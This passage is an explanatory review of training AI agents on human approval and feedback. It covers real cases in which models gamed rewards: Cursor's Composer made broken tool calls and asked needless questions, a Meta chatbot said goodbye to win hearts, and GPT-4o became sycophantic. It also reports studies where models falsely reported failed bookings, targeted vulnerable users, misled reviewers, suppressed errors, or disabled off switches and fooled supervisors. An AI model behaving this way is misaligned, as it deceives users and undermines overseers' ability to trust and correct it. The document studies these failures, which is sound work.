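Researchers have relaxed several of the conditions, although their methods still need some way to find out the right answer. The easiest condition to relax is needing a reviewer's answer to every case. Charusaie and colleagues propose training the predictor on all cases with known outcomes, and asking the reviewer only about cases chosen to help locate the reviewer's weaknesses. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses as few as 20 labelled examples per expert to train a model that fills in the missing answers. Its ten test experts are artificial, and each is always right about certain classes of image. A real reviewer's mistakes would be harder to predict from 20 examples.

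Dang and colleagues allow experts to come and go and their accuracy to change. Their system gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was right, and none on the experts it did not ask. To keep collecting information about all its options, it occasionally picks at random among the possible answers and the available experts. Under the paper's assumptions, its average excess loss stays below a limit proportional to 1 ÷ T^(1/3), where T is the number of cases, so cutting that limit to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. A shop that handles refunds might accept sending random cases to a reviewer, but it probably would not want its agent to pay refunds at random.

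Mou and colleagues track a reviewer's accuracy with a running record that changes only when the system defers a case and someone verifies the answer. If a tired reviewer makes a mistake and the system then stops deferring cases to them, the record will still show the mistake after they have recovered.

An expert with a steady bias can still be useful. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Their system learns a correction and adds it to the expert's answer:

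final answer = m + Δ(m − h)

The system corrects an expert's answer by an amount that depends on how far the answer is from the system's own prediction. If a refund reviewer regularly awarded $10 too much, the system could learn to subtract $10. Poor early corrections can make a good expert look useless, so the method favours experts whose corrected answers might still be good. On four test streams, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

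This works for weather because the actual temperature becomes known regardless of the prediction, but a shop may never learn the correct amount of a refund. Also, no correction can help when a reviewer approves everything.

Lykouris and Weng study moderation when people can't review every post. Platforms commonly send people the kinds of post whose average harm is close to the line between keeping and removing. Suppose every post of one kind has a harm of 0.1, while half the posts of another kind have a harm of 5 and the other half a benefit of 7. The first kind is closer to the line, but reviewing it is pointless because every post should be removed. The second kind has an average harm of −1, so the platform would keep all of it without review, and reviewing it would prevent an average harm of 2.5 per post. Lykouris and Weng's method sends a post to a person if the expected benefit of review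 outweighs the delay to other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting.

In their model, each reviewer decision both settles a post and becomes training data. They cite Meta's description of its practice: "Every time reviewers make a decision, we use that information to train our technology." But they assume that a reviewer always sees a post's true harm. If reviewers consistently misjudge a kind of post, the algorithm will send them those posts at the right times but learn from their mistaken judgments.

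### How being asked changes the answer

Most of these methods assume that a reviewer would give the same answer whatever the system displayed. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 198 online participants. They each judged whether an animal was present in 80 wildlife-camera images that an AI model had deferred. They saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

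Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the model was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

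Seeing a wrong prediction lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 points, while seeing a correct one raised it by 5.1. The harm outweighed the benefit because the researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on exactly half. They attribute the difference to the same images being difficult for both people and the model. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, so they could do little to correct the model's errors and were easily swayed by them.

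A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred ones. In the data used to set the hand-over rule, individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time. The experiment used different people and much harder images, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a rule based on 96% would greatly overestimate how accurate people are on the cases they are handed.

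The wording of the screen also affects the labels. If a shop added "the agent could not decide" to its escalation screen, its reviewers might become more accurate, even with the same staff and cases. An approval prompt has to show the agent's proposal, but in an escalation like entry 3 the agent proposes nothing, so it does not influence the reviewer's answer. Such answers may make better training data. However, Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test showed a slightly different pattern.

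A system can also learn what to show the person. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses an expert and a source of information to give them, and incurs a penalty for each. An expert who does poorly without help can become the best choice with the right document. For a card dispute, attaching the card company's payment record might help more than choosing a stricter reviewer. Training still requires the right answer for every example.

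### Learning from takeovers

In robotics, a person often watches the machine work and takes control when something goes wrong. The robot can learn from when the person takes over and what they do next. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also uses the stretches in which the person does nothing, treating them as a sign that the robot is driving well enough.

The method learns a score Q(s, a) for how bad action a is in situation s. Training pushes the score to zero or below for actions the person allowed, and above zero for the last actions before the person took over. When the person is in control, training gives their action a lower score than every alternative. The robot then picks the action with the lowest score.

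The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to make a right turn without hitting anything. The new method needed 1,120 steps of driving, 311 of them by the human expert. A method that learned only from the expert's own driving needed 560 steps, 223 of them by the expert, but the car then weaved about. Its final jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for a human driver. Rescues tend to involve sharp steering, so a car that learns only from rescues learns to steer sharply. The periods when the expert did not step in gave the new method useful information about normal driving.

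The expert's silence was informative because they were watching all the time, could see trouble coming and had been told to intervene as consistently as possible. Bayes' rule applies to silence as it does to approvals. If a supervisor stops 95% of bad actions and 2% of good ones, silence multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.05. If a distracted supervisor stops only 30% of bad actions and still 2% of good ones, the multiplier is about 0.71, so silence is only weak evidence that an action is good.

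In simulation, Spencer and colleagues found that a car could not learn from an expert who almost never intervened. They acknowledge that supervisors must stay alert and that their method depends on a consistent expert. They labelled the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad, so a supervisor who reacts later than that leaves some bad steps labelled as good. When an agent refunds a customer twice, the mistake may not surface for weeks, and by then the whole transaction has been labelled good.

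Human takeovers are not always improvements. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The paper therefore treats corrections as soft guidance instead of examples to copy exactly. People may not notice a robot that moves towards the wrong result without stalling, so training on takeovers may reduce stalling more than it reduces errors.

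*MILE* (2025) tries to model when a particular person intervenes, instead of assuming a fixed rule. In its user study, people intervened around 30% to 40% of the time, and the model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. A developer could use such a model to give a person's silence less weight when that person rarely steps in. But the model doesn't show whether someone rarely steps in because the robot is doing well or because they don't notice its mistakes.

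The same uncertainty affects coding agents that run with automatic approval. An hour without interruption is reasonable evidence of consent if the user was following the work, but it is no evidence if they were away.

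## What has happened when acceptance was used as the reward?

Several companies have trained models to win acceptance or praise from users, and some have published what went wrong. Their products are code editors and chatbots, so the users weren't approving actions such as refunds. But the reward came from busy people reacting to a model's output in the middle of other work, much as it would with an approval log.

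### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor Tab is the model that suggests code as a programmer types in Cursor's editor. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of which suggestions users accept.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

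0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward shows only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. A developer who wanted a 40% cut-off would use 0.60 for an accepted suggestion and −0.40 for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

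Cursor changed the Tab model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions. The alternative was to train a separate model to filter out suggestions that users would probably reject, which Cursor believes GitHub did for Copilot. Cursor's method needs data from the version in training, because reactions to an older version no longer give a correct estimate of how to improve the new one. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects users' reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

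The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and are distracted by fewer unwanted ones. But because the training rewarded acceptance, the higher rate doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

GitHub got similar figures without using acceptance as the reward. To train the Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, it used a large reasoning model as a grader, with written criteria for unhelpful edits. It measured acceptance when it tested finished versions on users. Compared with the version it replaced, the November 2025 release showed suggestions 24.5% less often, had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, and had its suggestions hidden 25.6% less often. GitHub had also changed the training data and shortened the prompts, so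 the grader may account for only part of the improvement.

### What careless acceptance does to the cut-off

Cursor's calculation takes every acceptance at face value. It is easy to extend to careless users, although Cursor does not do so. Suppose users accept a share r of suggestions without reading them, and accept the rest with probability q, which now measures the quality of the suggestions. The overall chance of acceptance is r + (1 − r)q, and it reaches 25% when:

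q = (0.25 − r) / (1 − r)

| Suggestions accepted unread (r) | Quality needed for a suggestion to pay off (q) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 25% | 0% |

When users accept a quarter of suggestions without reading them, a suggestion that no attentive user would want has an expected reward of zero. Above that rate, the model gets the most reward by always making a suggestion.

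A developer who knew r could raise the cut-off to compensate. If r is 10%, rewards of 0.675 and −0.325 restore the 25% standard for the suggestions that people do read. But r varies between users and between kinds of suggestion, and the log doesn't record it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that Copilot's logs can't show whether a programmer was checking a suggestion or doing something else, such as reading documentation. It uses data from 21 programmers who had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each suggestion. A model that used these labels predicted acceptance with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for one that did not, so acceptance evidently depends a great deal on what people are doing when a suggestion appears.

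Careless acceptance is probably less common with code suggestions than with permission prompts. A programmer can reject a suggestion by doing nothing, but an agent that needs permission waits for an answer, and "yes" is usually the quickest way to get on with the work. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, so under a reward like Cursor's with any cut-off below 86.4%, an agent would on average gain by proposing them.

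### Short suggestions and long comments

Even when people read carefully, rewarding acceptance can favour suggestions that contain little to disagree with. If each line of code has an independent 90% chance of being right, a one-line suggestion is right 90% of the time and a ten-line suggestion only 35%. Mozannar and colleagues warned that a model rewarded for acceptance could favour partial completions over complete pieces of code.

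According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Developers said these did not meet their needs. GitHub now also counts accepted-and-retained characters, the suggested text that remains in the final code. Its newer model improved on this measure by 20% and on acceptance rate by 12%.

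Counting retained characters usefully ignores code that a user accepts and then deletes, but it gives more credit for longer code. An early version of the newer model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced overlong completions padded with comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. GitHub doesn't publish the formula for that reward, so retained characters may not have been the cause. Comments are an easy way to add length because they can't break the program and users have little reason to remove them. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

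### How Composer learned to avoid bad rewards

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can take many more kinds of action than a suggestion model, so it has more ways to avoid a bad reward. Cursor trains it on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe two bad habits that Composer learned because of flaws in the reward.

One case involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first left examples with broken calls, which can't run, out of the training data. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward for a failed attempt.

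A discarded example can't directly make broken calls more likely, so the effect was probably indirect. Every failed attempt that stayed in the data lowered the probability of the actions it contained. Because probabilities must add up to one, actions that weren't penalized, including broken calls, became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative. A refund shop would create the same incentive if it removed incomplete proposals from its log before training, even though removing them seems harmless.

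Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Under the rewards in the Tab example, an edit with a 15% chance of acceptance would lose 0.10 on average, while a question would lose nothing.

Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward seems to have given Composer little or no penalty for asking. Jackson and colleagues write only that a "particular quirk" in the reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing. Asking therefore remained advantageous however often Composer did it, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor discovered the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

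This is the clearest documented case of an agent learning to escalate selectively. The reward encouraged Composer to hand back tasks it expected to be penalized for, whether or not the user's answer would help.

An agent with this habit can raise its approval rate without making better decisions. Suppose the refund shop's reviewers approve 98% of the agent's proposals in 80 easy cases and 60% in 20 hard ones, for an overall rate of 90.4%. If the agent learns to escalate all the hard cases, its approval rate rises to 98%, but the reviewers have to settle 20 more cases themselves. A dashboard that tracks only approvals would not show this extra work.

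### Hearts, goodbyes and flattery

Meta's chatbots learned to ask too few questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings because hearts were more strongly linked to whether new users were still active in their second week.

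The researchers first trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict the chance that a reply would get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had the same weights on helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
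|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score, which comes from a separate model trained on the preferences of expert annotators, fell by about 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra per million replies, while about 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye".

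Users often send a heart when they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user had finished. In one example, it answered a greeting by telling the user that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

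The reward model had looked reliable before this. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to win hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. Even after training, it was right about the direction, since users sent more hearts to the versions it scored higher. But more hearts did not mean better replies in every respect, as the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Some of the gain probably was an improvement for users, because replies became warmer and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

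*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta study, concluded that models that predict user reactions are unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. It found that users often don't give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do react to the later concrete answer, so the prediction model favoured long answers over questions. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings would ask too few questions because they earn no reward, whereas Composer asked too many because they escaped a penalty. An approval log could push an agent either way, depending on how the developer scores an escalation.

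Nie and colleagues also found that the mix of positive and negative reactions varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply. They still use predicted reactions to help rank candidate answers when selecting training examples, which gives the chatbot less opportunity to exploit flaws in the predictions.

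In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

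Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions, released the update, and had to start withdrawing it within days.

### What real users catch and what they miss

Cursor argues that training on live use makes cheating easier to discover. In a simulation, an agent that cheats gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues write that real users, who have work to finish, are "less forgiving", so every attempt to game the reward effectively becomes a bug report.

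Simulations do have this weakness. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, examines attempts at simulated coding tasks in which software tests determine the reward. Attempts in which the agent looked up an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Cursor also encountered unexpected reward hacking when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on many synthetic tasks. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and try out tricks there.

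Live training has also produced modest gains. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after live training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures are close to the reward, so these gains are weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

The Qwen team ran independent tests. It collected 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers at the company used a coding assistant, and had a language model classify each user message by the user's reaction to the previous response. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team trained one model to imitate all the responses equally. It trained another to favour responses users had approved of and avoid those they had criticised, while still imitating those that received a neutral reaction.

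The model that learned from the feedback scored 28.1% on an internal software benchmark, and the other model scored 14.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, they scored 59.8% and 54.2%. Neither benchmark depends on users' approval, so the model must have learned something about writing correct code from the feedback.

Bare acceptances might not work as well, because these users were experts whose messages often explained what was wrong. The Qwen team also advises against using such feedback to train a reward model, because an agent would learn to exploit the difference between the reward model and what users want. Imitating only the responses that users hadn't criticised lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because even criticised responses contain a lot of useful work. A developer who trains only on approved actions risks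 the same drop.

Live tests can reveal when training has gone too far. In the project described by Nie and colleagues, a reward model based on user conversations scored the answers of one new version, V12, higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. When Meta tested V12 on users, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta has since tried to keep that rate below 65%. Engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, but in this case the drop kept Meta from trusting the reward.

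Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. When it doesn't, users' reactions may not expose the problem. OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic model. Cursor caught the excessive questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, and Han and colleagues examined the chatbot's replies by hand to see how they had changed. Developers' complaints did help GitHub recognise that acceptance rate was a poor target, perhaps because every user can see that trivial suggestions are a nuisance.

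Users will probably notice failures that interrupt their work, such as broken tool calls and pointless questions. They are less likely to notice harm that appears after the reward is given. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may take months to appear. Until then, the faulty code counts as an edit that the user kept. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome. Users should then find more faults in the finished work, though each judgment will also cover more work that they may not have checked.

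People also can't notice the absence of a good suggestion that the model never showed them, and they may be pleased with a false answer if it is friendly and confident. Sometimes the person who reacts isn't the one harmed by the mistake, as when a customer receives a refund twice. Users also can't penalise what an agent hides from them, and in simulations, models trained on user feedback have learned to deceive the people who rate them.

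## Can an agent learn to influence the person who approves?

An agent whose reward depends on a reviewer's verdict can increase that reward by proposing better actions or by changing what the reviewer sees and believes. Training reinforces both. Suppose the refund shop's reviewers approve 60% of doubtful refunds when the proposal mentions an earlier payment and 90% when it doesn't. Leaving out the payment then raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.9, so training makes the omission more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent planning to deceive anyone, as long as the agent sometimes leaves the payment out by chance.

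### A booking that never happened

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the retrained model. A company that retrained on thumbs up and thumbs down after every release would be doing much the same.

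The researchers chose four kinds of task in which they expected trouble:

| Task | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking travel, restaurants or events | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To report success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
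| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In one booking conversation, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns a database error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned such errors. After training, the model told users the booking had gone through, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. It also learned to question the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

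The user gives the rating before going to the theatre, so a log of this conversation would show a satisfied customer. The simulation may have made honesty look slightly worse than it is, because the error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets, which left the assistant fewer honest ways to help.

At first, every simulated user in the therapy task rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only some users susceptible. The model could read notes on each user's background and character. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost good ratings from the other 98%, so the model earned the most reward by telling users apart. The result held even when the notes did not describe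 the susceptible users as gullible.

Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of encountering no susceptible users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored no worse than it had before training.

Paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. Workplace reviewers may be easier to target. If the refund agent could see who was on duty, it might learn to submit doubtful refunds while reviewer A, who approves in six seconds, was working. Williams and colleagues did not test this, but the agent would need the same skill a model uses to tell two kinds of user apart.

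A small share of malicious feedback can also change a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that ordinary users, who can only rate a model's answers, can make it spread false information to other users by submitting a few malicious ratings.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up to 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy task fell only a little, although the model's scores on safety tests improved. A plausible reason is that the safety examples did not resemble the conversations in which harmful behaviour was rewarded, so the model could learn to respond safely to the former while still behaving harmfully in the latter.

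They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best on every task, and training still rewarded influence too subtle for the filter to recognise. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the borderline ones it let through were enough to teach the model the harmful behaviour. In the booking task, the filter stopped the false reports of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

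When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An agent's stated reasons, which many approval screens display, may therefore be a poor guide to why it proposes something.

The experiments show that the incentive can produce harmful behavior, but not how often it does so in real products. The users were simulated, and most conversations had only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. The models were small, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic ChatGPT update, which suggests that real users' ratings can have a similar but weaker effect.

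### When the reviewer sees only part of the work

The false booking reports worked because users could not see the tool's error. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what training does in general when people see only part of what an agent did. They assume that a reviewer guesses what happened out of sight and rates the work by its average value under that guess. On average, then:

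apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training maximises the apparent value of an agent's work. If it produces an agent that looks better than the best possible agent but does worse work, reviewers must be overestimating that agent more or underestimating it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification when the agent sacrifices real value to reduce the underestimation. They prove that such an agent must do at least one of these, provided that the same events always look the same to the reviewer.

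The paper's example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. If the installation fails and the agent suppresses the error, the reviewer sees an empty log, which could also mean that the agent never tried. Suppose the reviewer values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0 (the figures are invented). The reviewer then values an empty log at −6p, where p is the probability they give to a hidden failure. Hiding the error earns a better rating than showing it unless p is above 83%. A successful installation looks the same either way, so always suppressing errors doesn't lower the agent's rating when the installation works.

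Overjustification comes from too much suspicion. In the second example, the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds, so a distrustful reviewer assumes the agent skipped the job. The agent learns to turn on a long, detailed log that the reviewer would rather not read. A refund agent in the same position might attach two pages of policy quotations to an $18 refund or run unnecessary checks. Reviewers who become more suspicious to discourage hidden errors may instead lead agents to add more of this unneeded material.

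A developer who knew how reviewers interpret missing information could correct for it. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the reviewer's beliefs into account found it in three, once by luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information, because the reviewer could not tell a successful installation with suppressed errors from one without. Real reviewers' beliefs are much harder to specify than simulated ones. Showing reviewers more information is more practical. Volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen included earlier steps.

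### Convincing people who can check

A model can also mislead reviewers who have all the material in front of them but little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with real people (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They trained two models of about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs.

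The rewards imitated human judgment. Two reward models scored the answers to questions, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on people's general preferences among chatbot responses. A program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests. After training, 35 reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training.

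| | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. With the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than chance.

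Carelessness does not explain the change, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The later programs were harder to read and better at passing the kind of test people write. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, but it passed every test the reviewer tried. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers.

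When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was the main cause of the problem. A detection method that reads a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained on the flawed reward.

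The models were small by current standards. The time limits were tight, but a reviewer with a queue of refunds may have less than three minutes for each. The models had also never received a verdict from these reviewers. An agent trained on its own reviewers' approvals could adapt more closely to their blind spots.

### When people block or change an action

Reviewers also stop agents and correct their work, as reviewer B did by rejecting the $129.99 refund and paying $79.99 by hand. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an agent learns to avoid such interventions depends on the learning algorithm.

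In the main test, an agent chooses between a real task and a simulation of it. Doing the job properly earns 2 points in the real task and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting a flaw earns one more point in either. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

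| Algorithm | What the agent learned to do | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and "virtual" Sarsa | Choose the real task and try to exploit the flaw, although the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| "Empirical" Sarsa | Choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploit the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Do the job properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task | Just under 3 |

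Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 runs. Q-learning assigns a reward to the action that was carried out. When the supervisor turns an exploit into an abort, the loss lowers the value the agent assigns to aborting, and the agent continues to value the exploit as if nobody would block it. Evolution strategies compare the total rewards of whole policies, so they keep a policy that fools the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa takes future interventions into account but not the current one, so it learned to avoid the place where the supervisor intervenes but not to disguise what it does.

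Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably the most desirable, because their attempts to exploit the flaw remain visible. In a second test, the algorithms that ignored interventions left an off switch alone, while the other two learned to disable it. Ignoring interventions also has a drawback, because in a third test the same agents walked into a hazard that made most of their later moves random.

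These were tiny artificial worlds, and developers usually train language models with a different family of algorithms, policy gradients. REINFORCE, the only policy-gradient algorithm in the study, behaved differently from all the others, and Langlois and Everitt left it to future work. Their results therefore do not predict what a language-model agent would do.

They do show why it matters which action receives the credit. If the shop's log credited the agent's $129.99 proposal with the good outcome of reviewer B's $79.99 payment, the agent would learn to rely on being corrected. Once a developer gives rejections a low reward, the agent is no longer indifferent to them, and training favours whatever prevents them, including concealment.

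### The case for approval in advance

Approval also has defenders as a training signal. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action they expect an overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. Such an agent does not pursue an outcome for its own sake, so it has no reason to attempt a scheme that the overseer would not endorse. The hope is that a careless overseer would make the agent sloppy, not hostile. However, the overseer in this proposal might think for a few hours before rating an action, while reviewer A took six seconds.

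Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method with a similar aim. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the rewards of this step and all later ones:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's own forecast of how useful the step will be later. The agent still learns to take useful early steps, but only those whose usefulness the overseer can see.

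Suppose the refund agent writes a note in a customer's file today, and a reviewer reads it tomorrow before deciding on a refund. Reviewers approve 95% of accurate notes and 90% of slanted ones, but they approve the refund 60% of the time after an accurate note and 90% of the time after a slanted one. If training adds the note's approval to the refund's, a slanted note scores 1.80 on average and an accurate one 1.55. If training counts only the note's own approval, the accurate note scores higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.90.

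Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a Gemini 1.5 Flash model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made a high score simple to get. With MONA, it received the same rewards but did not learn to do this. It scored lower on its own tests and much higher on independent ones.

In another task, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then based its decisions on the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. Given the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and an English one as having very little disposable income. The MONA model did not do this. More generally,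 training against a monitor's flags can teach an agent to hide a behaviour instead of stopping it.

### What this asks of the reviewer

The reviewer has to judge each step by its likely usefulness, without seeing the result. The signalling returned in the loan task when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. Forecasts don't have to be perfect, since even quite noisy ones worked in a simple grid world if training also looked a few steps ahead.

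Steps must also be small enough for the reviewer to understand, because MONA does not prevent harm within a single step, and approving a long script counts as one step. The agent still benefits from convincing the reviewer that an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues say that letting the agent explain itself first can make this worse. MONA would therefore not have stopped the persuasive wrong answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, or a false report that a booking had succeeded.

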